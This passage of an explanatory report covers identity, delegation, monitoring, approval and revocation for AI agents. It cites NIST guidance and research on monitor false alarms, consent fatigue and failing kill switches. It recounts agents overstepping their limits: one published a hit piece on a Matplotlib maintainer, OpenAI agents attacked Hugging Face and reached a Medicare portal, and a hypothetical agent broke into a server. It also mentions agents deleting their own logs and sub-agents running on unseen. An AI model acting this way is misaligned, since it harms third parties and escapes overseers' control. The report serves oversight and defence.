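2. The householder signs in through an identity provider, perhaps the family's bank, and signs a delegation. It names the agent and lets it spend up to $1,500 on four airline tickets before the end of the month.
3. The agent finds tickets for $1,400, signs the order with its own key, and sends the airline the order and the delegation.
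4. The airline checks both signatures and makes sure that the delegation names the agent that signed the order. It compares the price and date with the delegation's terms, and confirms that nobody has cancelled it.
5. The airline issues the tickets and files the order with the delegation.

If the agent tries to spend $2,400, the airline can refuse at step 4. If the airline accepts the order anyway, its own files prove it ignored the limit. It also doesn't need to argue about apparent authority, because it has seen the actual authority in writing.

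The agent's signature in step 3 protects against theft, because a thief who copied this delegation would also need the agent's key to use it. NIST notes that many current tokens, by contrast, work for anyone who holds them.

These checks would not catch a booking for the wrong week, because every signature the airline examined would be valid. Dominic Forrest of iProov, a company that sells identity checks, raised this problem at an industry conference, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. An agent can prove that it is genuine even if nobody has confirmed that its principal wants the purchase. The householder could write the travel dates into the delegation, and probably should, but specifying every detail would mean doing most of the agent's work.

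### When one agent passes the job to another

The household agent might ask a flight-search agent to find the tickets, which might use a third agent to pay for them. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the sign-in standard, requires systems to check the whole delegation chain and reduce permissions at every step. The family might authorise $1,500 for travel, the household agent might pass on $1,400 for flights, and the payment agent might receive permission to pay one airline exactly $1,385. This would limit how much a mistake late in the chain could cost the family.

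Current systems can't do this reliably between companies. OAuth assumes that a person is present to consent and that authority passes only once, from the person to one application. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, found no production-ready standard that lets every service in a longer chain trace the authority back to the person who started the chain. In the example, the airline may know that a payment agent acted for a flight-search agent but have to rely on another party's account of the rest of the chain.

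### NIST's ten tenets

In February 2026, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) was still asking the public how to bind an agent's identity to a human's and how to handle authority that an agent exercises on someone's behalf. More than 600 responses arrived. On 27 October, Harold Booth and three colleagues published ten principles based partly on those responses, in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). Going by the summary in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they secure three things:

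| What the tenets secure | What they ask for | In the household |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Each agent has an identity of its own, which others can trace to whoever launched it | The airline can distinguish the agent from the householder and link the two |
| Authority | Access is minimal, temporary and revocable; permissions stay separate from what the agent decides to try; humans step in when the stakes rise | The $1,500 limit holds even if a deceptive email persuades the agent to spend more |
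| Evidence | Actions go into a tamper-evident record that the agent can't alter | The family and the airline can rely on the same history |

The tenets depend on each other. Even a perfect record of actions taken under a shared password can't show who took them, and giving an agent a separate identity helps little if it can edit the record of its own actions.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. It plans demonstrations for companies and consumers, followed by a practical guide. The consumer case is harder because an airline has little control over which agent a family uses, whereas an employer can issue identities to its own agents.

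### An ID for each running agent

A signed delegation is useful to an airline that asks for one before selling a ticket, but a hotel with phantom bookings may just need an identifying number to quote in its complaint. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposed giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, and making information about that instance available to those who deal with it. This could include its safety certificates and whom to contact to shut it down.

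The focus on instances makes sense because many products use the same few models. If the hotel had learned only that the agent ran on GPT, many millions of users would still have been possible matches. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), which develops the idea, compares agent IDs to the process IDs that let a computer's operating system stop one misbehaving program and leave the others running.

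Chan and colleagues think IDs are most justified where an AI system could have a large effect, for example by moving money or contacting people. They also expect demand from important organisations to encourage adoption. But an agent without an ID may pass for a person. John Fiske of the Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity, considers this one of the biggest risks, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. A hotel that bans agents without IDs gives their operators a reason to disguise them. It would probably do better to reward identification, for instance by letting identified agents hold a room for a day without paying and asking everyone else for a payment card.

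### Cheap pseudonyms

An ID makes exclusion effective only if the ID is hard to replace. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), when people in online markets could already escape a bad reputation by signing up under a new name. The problem is worse with AI agents because, as Fiske points out, people can create them without any standard process for issuing credentials and can copy them in large numbers.

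Suppose an operator gains $500 by cheating a hotel, and registering a new agent costs $5. When the hotel bans the old agent, the operator registers another and is still $495 ahead, and he can repeat this every day.

Now suppose that every agent needs a deposit of $1,000, which its operator forfeits if a complaint succeeds. Cheating once and starting again brings in $500 and costs $1,005, so he loses $505. More generally, let *G* be the gain from cheating, *D* the deposit, *c* the cost of a new identity, and *q* the probability that he forfeits the deposit. If he will need a new identity either way, cheating pays when

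*G* > *qD* + *c*

With these figures, the deposit deters him as long as he expects to forfeit it more than 49.5% of the time. If only a quarter of complaints succeed, the deposit has to be more than $1,980. It also has to cover everything the agent can do before the first complaint is settled. An operator who cheats ten hotels in one night gains $5,000, so losing $1,000 won't stop him. Whoever holds the deposit therefore needs to limit how many bookings an agent can have open at once.

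Honest operators get their deposits back, but at 5% interest, tying up $1,000 costs them $50 a year, plus whatever they risk losing to false complaints. A large company can easily afford that, but many families and students don't have $1,000 to spare. The company behind an assistant could put up the money for its customers' agents, which would give it a good reason to supervise those agents. It would also make it harder for small companies to compete.

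Probation avoids the upfront payment by giving newcomers worse terms until they have built up a record. A hotel might make new agents pay in advance for their first 20 stays. Friedman and Resnick called this paying dues, and proved that, under the assumptions of their model, no other arrangement sustains much more cooperation when new names are free. But to deter a $500 fraud, probation has to cost the operator at least $495 each time he starts again. Honest newcomers bear that cost too, and they never get it back, as they would a deposit. A patient cheat can also behave well until probation ends and then steal something worth more.

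Registration ties every agent to a verified person or company, so the ban follows the operator. If honest dealing with the hotel would earn the operator $2,000 over the next few years, being banned now costs him $2,000 rather than $5. Newcomers need documents instead of savings, which excludes people who lack documents. Some cheats will set up a new company or pay a stranger to register for them. An operator banned by mistake can't start over, so registration needs a good appeals process and probably bans that expire.

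### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an AI agent with a name but no known owner came into conflict with Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain Matplotlib as a volunteer. Matplotlib is charting software downloaded about 130 million times a month, according to a copy of Shambaugh's account on the Longterm Wiki. The agent, called crabby-rathbun on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, offered a small improvement to the software. Willison (2026) wrote on 12 February that Shambaugh closed the request because an AI system had clearly written it, and that the agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking him.

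The post accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping" and claimed he had rejected the code only because he didn't welcome AI agents, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. The agent had searched his earlier contributions for material to portray him as a hypocrite.

At this stage, Shambaugh could reply to the agent or complain to GitHub, which could suspend the account, but he had no way to reach the operator. When The Decoder published *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, the agent was still active and nobody had claimed responsibility.

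The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that he described the project as a "social experiment" to find out whether an agent could contribute to free software by itself. He said he had neither commissioned the post nor read it before publication, and he apologised. Shambaugh therefore had an explanation within days, but only because the operator chose to give one, and he still did not know the operator's name.

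This case was the opposite of the shared-password problem. The agent ran on an isolated machine with its own accounts, so nobody could mistake its posts for its owner's, but nothing public linked the agent to its owner. The operator also switched between models from different companies, so no single company would have seen everything the agent did.

Without such a link, outsiders also couldn't check his story. He may have had nothing to do with the post, or he may have asked for it and blamed the agent afterwards. 404 Media called the author an "alleged AI agent" and noted that many posts on Moltbook, a social network for agents, had come from humans. A tamper-evident record of the operator's instructions could have helped settle whether he asked for the post, if someone other than the operator had kept it.

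GitHub's terms require a human to take responsibility for an automated account and to provide a valid email address. An email address is about as easy to get as any pseudonym, but GitHub could have used it to forward a complaint. If the operator really hadn't read the post, a forwarded complaint might have led him to take it down the same day. Requiring a $1,000 deposit would be a bad solution here because very few people would pay it for permission to give away code.

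### Privacy and anonymity

Some people have good reasons not to be traceable. A woman leaving a violent partner might use an agent to find a hotel in another city, and an employee might use one to contact a journalist. If every request carried a verified name, each hotel that quoted a price would learn who was asking, and data brokers could piece together a family's plans from hundreds of requests. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* also warns that attackers could steal IDs or use them to target particular agents and their users. Shambaugh's experience partly supports the objection, since working under his real name allowed the agent to search his record.

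An operator can be traceable without being publicly named. A registrar could check who the operator is and issue a different pseudonym for each business the agent deals with. A given hotel would always see the same pseudonym for that operator and could ban it, but two hotels that compared records couldn't tell that their pseudonyms belonged to the same operator. Friedman and Resnick proposed a similar scheme in which each person would receive one free pseudonym for each setting and could never replace it, and cryptography would prevent even the issuer from knowing whose it was.

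Their version allows exclusion but makes it impossible to find anyone who owes money. To make debtors traceable, the registrar has to keep the link between pseudonym and name, and disclose it only after an independent body has upheld a complaint. The hotel would submit the pseudonym and its booking records, and the operator could respond without being named. If the hotel won, it would be paid from the operator's deposit and would learn the name only if the deposit didn't cover the loss.

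American courts already do something like this for anonymous internet users. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court held that a company suing anonymous critics must try to notify them and present enough evidence to support its claim before a judge orders anyone to identify them. The judge must also weigh the strength of the case against the critics' right to speak anonymously. Courts apply this test before trial, so it protects anonymity less than waiting for a final decision would, but victims don't have to wait years to learn whom they are suing.

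The registrar is the weak point, because hackers and some governments would want its list of names. The woman leaving her partner would be hidden from the hotel, but perhaps not from a partner who works for the police. Splitting the records between two organisations, so that neither could identify anyone alone, would reduce this risk without removing it. Asking for IDs less often also helps. An agent that is only comparing room prices doesn't need one, and the hotel has little reason to ask until the agent tries to hold a room.

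## Monitoring an agent in time to act

The hotel learns who is behind the phantom bookings only after its rooms have stood empty. Monitoring could have prevented this, but only if someone had noticed the problem and responded before the harm became permanent. If the household agent holds ten rooms for a trip three weeks away, someone who reads its record every evening can release nine of them while the hotel can still sell them. The same evening check is too late for a private message that the agent has already sent to a stranger.

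### Before, during and after the act

*Visibility into AI Agents*, an early paper by Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), set much of the agenda for later work. It proposed identifiers for agents, real-time monitoring that flags problems as they happen, and activity logs that people can investigate afterwards. Many companies also ask a person to approve certain acts in advance. Approval, observation and audit prevent different harms:

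| Check | What it can prevent | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before an act | A single irreversible act, such as paying a non-refundable fare | Harm spread over many acts that each look fine |
| Observation during a task | Harm that builds up, such as a tenth provisional booking for one trip | Harm that is complete in one step |
| Audit afterwards | Repeats of a failure, and losses that somebody can still reverse | The first irreversible harm |

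Some harms are visible only to an auditor, although an audit seems the weakest of these methods because it starts after the damage. If agents turn down bicycle buyers because of their names, each refusal may come with a plausible excuse, so a parent asked to approve one has no reason to object. The company that provides the assistant can see the pattern if it compares 3,000 refusals across all its customers.

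A company can also delay an agent's actions so there is more time to stop them. If it holds every outgoing email for ten minutes, a monitor that takes two minutes to check an email has time to block it. The drawback is that the delay can make an action fail. For example, the last seats on a flight may sell while the agent's payment is on hold.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, is voluntary guidance on agents that do things nobody told them to do. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, it recommends monitoring the model, the software that connects it to its tools, the computer it runs on, and the network.

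Each of these monitors covers gaps in the others. A network monitor can show that 400 messages left the computer in an hour, even if the agent's own record omits them. But somebody could learn that the agent planned to hold ten rooms and use one only by reading the model's output.

Ordinary security tools are less useful here because they mostly look for intruders. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports a warning from a NIST workshop in May that conventional monitoring of networks, devices and logins may not capture unauthorised acts by agents. When the household agent spends $2,400 against a limit of $1,500, it uses a genuine card and login, so the spending does not look like a break-in.

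Someone also has to be able to watch the agent. The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh ran it on his own machine, so there was no assistant provider to monitor it. Chan, Ezell and colleagues anticipated this problem and considered whether the companies that supply computing power and online services could monitor such agents. In Shambaugh's case, the monitor would have been GitHub or the companies whose models the agent used.

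### What a useful log holds

A log should let somebody who wasn't there reconstruct what happened. For the trip to Lisbon in the wrong week, it would need to include:

- the version of the model and the instructions it had
- the email from which the agent took the term dates
- each search, message and payment, with the time
- what the approval screen displayed and what the parent tapped

A log that records only "approved, 10:52 pm" would help a company blame the parent, but a copy of the screen might show that the dates were in tiny type.

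Under the US guidance, organisations should also record rejected actions, National Law Review reports. An agent that tries and fails four times to enter the family's bank account hasn't harmed anyone, but the company would want to know before a fifth attempt succeeds. The agencies call such an event a near-miss if it presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a real incident.

Investigators can't make up for an incomplete log by running the agent again. According to ExecutiveGov, the same AI system may produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. If the company reruns the Lisbon task once and gets the right week, it learns very little. It might have to run the task a hundred times with last year's email in the inbox and a hundred times without it.

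The log also has to be somewhere the agent can't change it. Even without trying to hide anything, an agent whose job is to free up disk space might delete its own records. IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI* relays a suggestion that companies configure agents, or the platforms that run them, to write their outputs to a plain text file at each stage of a task. This takes little effort and helps people find mistakes. But the file is much better evidence if the platform writes it, because an agent that keeps its own record can leave things out.

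Engineers can make changes to a log visible by chaining its entries. Each new entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one, a short code that changes completely if anybody alters a single digit. If somebody changes the price in entry 50 from $2,400 to $1,400, that entry no longer matches the fingerprint in entry 51. But anyone who controls the whole file can hide the change by recalculating all the later fingerprints, so the company has to regularly send the latest fingerprint to someone else, perhaps an outside auditor. This protects the family against the company as well as the agent.

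A detailed log is a privacy risk, since it may contain the family's travel plans and their friends' messages. Chan, Ezell and colleagues warned about this risk and about the power that monitoring could give to whoever does it. Deleting logs after 30 days would reduce the risk, but then nobody could use them to investigate a failure discovered later.

Companies have little official help with these choices so far. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may revise its log-management guidance to cover AI models and the forensic evidence investigators need. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas that need future work.

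### A hundred harmful actions in a million

No company can have people read everything its agents do, so most monitoring is automatic. When harmful actions are rare, even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. If 100 of a million actions are harmful, a monitor that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest raises 95 real alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real.

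Let *b* be the share of actions that are harmful, *r* the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches, and *f* the share of harmless actions that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are real is

*rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

With *b* at 0.0001, *r* at 0.95 and *f* at 0.01, the share of alarms that are real is 0.94%. Catching every harmful action would raise this only to 0.99%, because harmless actions are so much more common that they cause almost all the alarms. For half the alarms to be real with *r* still at 0.95, the monitor could flag only about one in 10,500 harmless actions.

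If each alarm takes three minutes to check, 10,094 alarms take 505 hours. That is a week's work for more than 14 people, each checking about 700 alarms and finding six or seven real ones. A reviewer who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 99% of the time, so a manager can't judge reviewers by how often they are right.

Even conscientious people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, a task that resembles screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Suppose a monitor flags 95 of every 100 harmful actions. If the staff who review its alarms also miss 30%, they will catch only about 67. Reading logs differs from searching images, so the miss rate could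 be quite different, but there is no obvious reason to expect the problem to disappear.

A second monitor can check the first one's alarms. If it confirms 90% of the real ones and 2% of the false ones, reviewers get about 285 alarms, of which 30% are real. But the two monitors together miss 14 or 15 harmful actions, while the first alone missed five. This calculation assumes that the monitors don't tend to make the same mistakes, which is doubtful if they run on the same model.

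*Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a two-stage monitor of the company's coding agent wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. With 100 harmful actions in a million, those rates would produce about 4,080 alarms, of which 83 would be real. That would still overwhelm a small team, but most of the alarms never reach a person. After a block, the agent has to look for a safer way to do the task, and the user gets involved only after repeated blocks. A false alarm then takes a few seconds of computing rather than three minutes of somebody's attention.

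Some signals produce few false alarms. The US guidance recommends "canaries" to detect agents that have left their intended boundaries, according to National Law Review. A canary can be a decoy, such as a fake customer account that no legitimate task involves, so any use of it deserves immediate attention. But canaries miss mistakes that an agent makes within its boundaries, such as booking the wrong week.

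The monitor may also need checking. Many monitors are language models that read what an agent writes, so the agent's text might influence their judgement. The guidance tells organisations to treat that text as possibly hostile and to test how well their monitors resist manipulation. IT Brew describes a "guardian agent" that combines AI-based checks with fixed rules. This seems sensible because an agent's wording can't change the result of a fixed numerical check, such as whether $2,400 exceeds $1,500.

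### How carefully people approve

Approving an agent's actions in advance avoids the problem of delay, and is the safeguard users see most often. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) gives good reasons to doubt it. Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies ask. They fail to correct an algorithm's bad advice and sometimes override good advice. He also argued that the policies can make matters worse, because a promise of human oversight makes a faulty system look safe and directs blame at the person overseeing it.

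Green wrote about officials who use algorithms to help them decide matters such as bail or benefits. A parent approving a flight has an easier job because they know which week they want to travel. But the parent gets the notification during dinner, whereas officials usually have some training and time set aside for the decision.

NIST warned in August 2026 that relying heavily on human approval leads to "consent fatigue". It compared the problem to an attack in which criminals flood someone's phone with login requests until the person accepts one. When an agent asks too often, users similarly learn to click "allow" by reflex to keep the work moving. A log that records 60 approvals in an afternoon is therefore not evidence that the user understood what they were agreeing to.

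Some figures on how people behave in practice come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the agent it studied. It reported in *Claude Code auto mode* that users approve 93% of the agent's requests for permission. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), it found that new users let the coding agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions of experience.

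The 93% approval rate is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks. If 99% of the requests were harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99% of them. The overall rate doesn't measure how people respond to the harmful requests, which is what matters. A company could measure this by inserting a few fake harmful requests and counting how many of them users approve. Airports similarly add images of weapons to luggage scans to keep screeners alert. Without such a test, a company has no good basis for claiming that its approval step protects anyone.

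Anthropic also found that experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. The difference could also arise because people who are good at supervising agents are more likely to keep using them. Watching instead of approving each step may be reasonable for programmers, who can usually undo what a coding agent has done. But nobody is watching when a family lets an agent book flights while everyone is asleep.

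### Saving approval for rare acts

The best reply to Green and NIST is that approval fails mainly because people use it for too many things. Anthropic estimated in the same study that only 0.8% of the actions taken through its developer platform were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An AI model classified the actions, so the estimate is rough. If it is roughly right, an agent that asks only before irreversible actions would ask about eight times in 1,000 actions. At 30 seconds each, those approvals would take four minutes, while approving all 1,000 actions would take more than eight hours and people would be unlikely to check each one properly.

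The value of asking depends on the stakes. Let *h* be the chance that an act is harmful, *L* the loss if it is, *d* the chance that the person notices, and *c* the cost of their attention. Approval is worth asking for when

*dhL* > *c*

Suppose the 30 seconds an approval takes are worth 50 cents and the person notices 70% of harmful acts. Approval is then worthwhile only if a harmful act would cause a loss of more than about $7,100 when one act in 10,000 is harmful, or about $143 when one in 200 is. So a company should ask before the agent buys a non-refundable fare, but not before it opens a timetable. People may also notice a larger share of harmful acts when they get few requests, which is another reason to ask rarely.

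NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as another way to reduce the number of requests for approval. The householder might agree at the start to four return tickets to Lisbon for less than $1,500, with the dates shown in large type. The agent would have to ask again only if it departed from the plan.

The agent shouldn't decide which acts are irreversible and need approval, because if it misclassified one, nobody would be asked to check it. An approval step also protects people only if silence counts as refusal. In IMDA's hypothetical example, Alice was asleep, and her agent broke into a server when it should have waited. Finally, a series of reversible acts can do lasting harm. Each of the ten rooms is easy to cancel, so no single booking would trigger a request, and the company needs a separate limit on how many the agent can hold at once.

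### How long two incidents went unnoticed

Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents in 2026 show how slow monitoring can be, even at a company with strong reasons to do it well. In June, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a security test.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
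| When it happened | 11 to 13 July | 18 June |
| When OpenAI learned of its agents' role | 20 July | August |
| Delay from the start | 9 days | 44 to 74 days |
| Who disclosed it first | Hugging Face, on 16 July | OpenAI, to the Australian government on 10 September |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers. The attack had been over for a week by then, so whatever monitoring OpenAI had during the test did not stop it.

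Investigators could later reconstruct much of the attack from the records, but nobody acted on them in July while it was going on, so a shortage of records doesn't seem to have been the main problem. DeBardeleben describes the attacker as a single agent, but METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, later counted about 700 participating agents out of some 1,200. It also found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. No person could have read all of that in three days, but a program might have noticed that supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages at all.

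In the Medicare case, OpenAI took at least 44 days to find out what had happened, and then another 10 to 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it found out. Better monitoring could have shortened the first delay, but the second depended on how quickly OpenAI decided to share what it knew.

The two cases are a poor basis for estimating the usual delay, because the news rarely covers incidents that a monitor stops within a minute and can't cover those nobody has noticed. They do show that a developer with access to its agents' records may learn about an attack after the victim does. They also show that keeping logs for 30 days may not be enough, since a log from 18 June would have been deleted before August.

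### Telling the victims

After an agent gets into someone's system, the victim needs to know so it can limit the damage. It may have to change its passwords, check whether the agent copied anything, and warn its customers. It also needs to save its logs. A government office that deleted its access records after 60 days would have had no records of the intrusion left to examine when OpenAI's notice arrived.

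Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the US guidance overlooks the victims. He counts 84 days between the Medicare incident and OpenAI's notice to Australia, and gives 72 days for a case involving Anthropic. Parnes has a commercial interest in the subject because he co-founded a security company, but the dates support what he says about Medicare.

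The criticism is only partly fair, because one of the guidance's ten practices covers victims. Under that practice, as National Law Review describes it, organisations should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, even if they weren't the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with those responding to the incident. This is close to what Hugging Face or the Australian government would have wanted. But the practices are voluntary, and most cover how the organisation running the agent should manage its own systems. They include little on what a small hotel should do when somebody else's agent fills its calendar.

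The guidance also counts an event as a "control incident" only if the agent did something significant that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to do. If a deceptive email tricks the household agent into forwarding a friend's message, that doesn't count, because the instruction came from an attacker. The distinction helps investigators work out what went wrong with the agent, but the friend loses just as much privacy whether or not an attacker was involved.

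A binding deadline would do more for victims. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach of personal data, and it can supply the details later. OpenAI would have missed such a deadline in the Medicare case even if it had learned about the incident on the last day of August. Companies reasonably worry about raising false alarms, but a short notice of what is known and what isn't would usually be enough for a victim to start checking.

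The 72 hours begin only when the organisation becomes aware of the breach. Such a deadline therefore does not shorten the delay in noticing a breach, and a company that monitors its agents badly may never have to notify anyone. Legislators could start the 72 hours when a competent monitor would have noticed the breach, although companies and regulators would then argue about what counts as competent. The US guidance might help to settle that. National Law Review expects it to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, which would give it some force in a negligence claim although it is voluntary.

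Contracts could also set deadlines for reporting incidents. According to ExecutiveGov, participants at the NIST workshop wanted stronger terms on incident notification between AI suppliers and their customers. Such terms would help the company that sells the household assistant if the model's developer discovered a fault, but they would not help the hotel, which has no contract with either of them.

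Notification should also work in the other direction, since the victim may be the first to notice a problem. The US guidance recommends channels for outsiders to report problems. IT Brew quotes Ben Beath of the consulting firm Avanade, whose rule is that no agent goes live without a clearly identified person to contact if it breaks. He says the question of who that person is often "has no real answer". A hotel that receives ten bookings from one agent in a minute could report the problem before the assistant company's monitor flags anything, but only if it has an address to write to.

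## Withdrawing an agent's access

Suppose the hotel finds that address, and its complaint reaches the assistant company while the agent is still filling the calendar. Someone there clicks "stop". Whether this stops the bookings depends on what the button does, and many such buttons do less than people expect.

### Four things people call a kill switch

People use "kill switch" to mean at least four different things. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* uses the term for actions ranging from halting the most powerful models to cutting off one agent's access to a cloud service.

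| What somebody does | In the household | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the process | The assistant company ends the program that runs the agent | Bookings already sent, sub-agents, and other programs that hold the same key |
| Cancels credentials | The airline and the card company stop accepting the agent's key | The agent itself, along with any access that doesn't depend on that key |
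| Ends legal authority | The family tells the company that the agent may no longer buy anything for it | The software, which may still have a working card number |
| Disables the model for everyone | The developer stops running the model for its customers | Agents on other models, and copies of the model on other people's computers |

Disabling a model is a poor way to deal with one bad agent, because it also stops all the agents that other customers run on that model, including those doing useful or urgent work. It can also fail to stop the bad agent. The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh switched between models from several companies, so he could have replaced a disabled model the same day.

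Even stopping the process can fail. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) found gaps in the stop controls of six popular frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents. Five of them let a developer pause an agent until a person approves an action. In all five, the pause held back only the step that needed approval, and another step running alongside it could still take effect. For example, the agent might book a hotel while a parent is reviewing its request to buy flights and is about to reject the whole trip. Khan also found that some actions went through after the framework had reported a run as cancelled or timed out.

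When Khan ran real models on one of these frameworks, an action was carried out during a pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. This probably overstates the everyday risk, since on more natural customer-service tasks the models made changes one at a time and the problem didn't arise. Khan also proposes a fix, a separate gate that every action must pass through, and so may have an interest in finding the problem. But the tests of the frameworks used fixed programs with no AI model, so others can easily repeat them.

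Stopping an agent is harder still when its work has spread to other companies. *Airlock* (2026) compares the controls that agent software offers. Under A2A, a protocol through which agents of different companies communicate, an operator can ask to cancel only one task at a time. The protocol doesn't guarantee that a cancellation will succeed.

### Keys, tokens and gateways

Cancelling credentials avoids some of these problems because the airline or card company refuses the agent's requests, so the cancellation doesn't depend on the agent's own software. How quickly it takes effect depends on the type of credential.

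A long-lived key works until somebody cancels it. If the airline looks up the key at every request, cancelling it takes effect immediately. In practice, people forget the key exists. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?*, a commentary from a company that sells compliance software, notes that deleting an agent from a dashboard may leave all its keys working. Several programs may also share one key, and then nobody dares to cancel it because they don't know what else will break.

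A short-lived token expires, perhaps after an hour, and the agent then has to get a new one from the issuer. The airline can check the issuer's signature and the expiry time without contacting the issuer, which makes tokens fast and convenient. For the same reason, the airline may not know that the issuer has decided to withdraw the agent's access. The issuer can refuse to renew the token, but the airline may accept the old one until it expires.

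A revocation list can shorten that wait. The issuer publishes the credentials it has cancelled, and the airline either downloads the list periodically or asks about a particular credential when it needs to. If it downloads the list every 30 minutes, its copy can be up to 30 minutes out of date.

A gateway is a checkpoint between the agent and the services it uses. It looks up the agent's current permission at each request, so a cancellation can apply to the next one. This is probably the best arrangement for payments, but it requires every request to go through the gateway. An agent with the card number in its memory can bypass the gateway and pay directly. If the gateway breaks down, all the agents behind it stop too.

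Large companies have many gateways, and some keep their own copies of permissions so that they don't have to ask a central server each time. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what can go wrong. They split a cancellation into six stages:

1. The issuer records it.
2. The issuer's system queues a message about it.
3. The receiving system acknowledges the message.
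4. The receiving system stores the message.
5. Every gateway starts refusing the credential.
6. The agent's actions stop taking effect.

In the main test, two receiving systems each passed cancellations to four gateways. The researchers blocked one receiver from reaching its gateways, but it could still acknowledge and store the message, so the issuer saw no sign of a problem. The agent's credential still worked at the four gateways that hadn't received the cancellation, and 112 of 225 test actions took effect.

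The 112 actions show that a company can complete the first four stages and still have an agent that can act. They don't measure how often cancellation fails, because the researchers had assigned them to the blocked gateways in advance. A company can catch the problem by checking the last two stages. After cancelling the household agent's credential, the company could try to use it for a harmless request at each gateway. Help Net Security suggests recording when the company disabled an agent's identity and when anything last acted under it. If the second time is later, something is still using the agent's access.

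### Cancelling a chain of agents

Stopping a household agent doesn't necessarily stop the flight-search and payment agents further down its delegation chain. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that sub-agents can keep running unseen after the agent that launched them has ended, and recommends rechecking authority at every privileged action.

A simple approach is to cancel every credential that derives from the household agent's. This works if authority passes down a single line, but *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) shows that it can cancel too much when agents share helpers. Suppose the payment agent works for both the flight-search agent and a separate agent that pays the family's electricity bill. If the family withdraws the flight-search agent's permission to use it, the payment agent should still be able to pay for electricity. Companies can also cancel too little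 if each one cancels only the agents it can see. If the payment agent belongs to another company, it may keep its authority after every agent above it in the chain has lost theirs.

*VERA* gives an exact rule for this. Let *G* be the network of delegations, *e* the delegation that somebody withdraws, and reach(*G*) the set of agents that the principal's authority reaches. The agents that should lose authority are

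reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*)

An agent loses its authority only if every path from the principal to it went through a withdrawn delegation. When somebody withdraws several delegations at once, the software has to remove all of them before it works out which agents still have authority. Suppose a payment agent has authority through two delegations, one for flight search and one for electricity, and somebody withdraws both. If the software checks each delegation separately, it finds each time that the agent still has authority through the other, so it cancels nothing.

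The rule suits a change of plans better than an emergency. If the family suspects that a thief controls the payment agent, it should cut the agent off completely and pay the electricity bill by hand. The rule determines which agents keep their authority, but not which pending tasks they may finish. For example, the payment agent may still have an unpaid order for flights. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) would let the agent finish that order only if somebody explicitly attached it to a source of authority that is still valid and covers it. The agent's permission to pay for electricity wouldn't cover flights.

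A cancellation also takes time to reach every agent in a chain. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) simulated ten agents with three levels of delegation, and even the fastest method let about 15 operations through before the cancellation had reached every agent. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes a method that doesn't depend on the cancellation arriving. Its "heartbeat" credentials lapse unless the parent agent keeps proving that it is still active. If the company shuts down the household agent, the heartbeat stops and its sub-agents soon lose their access. However, a brief network fault at the parent can also halt sub-agents that were working properly.

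### How many actions get through

The exposure from a bad agent is the number of actions it can take between going wrong and losing its access. If it takes *r* actions a minute, the exposure is

*r* × (time to detect + time to decide + time to take effect)

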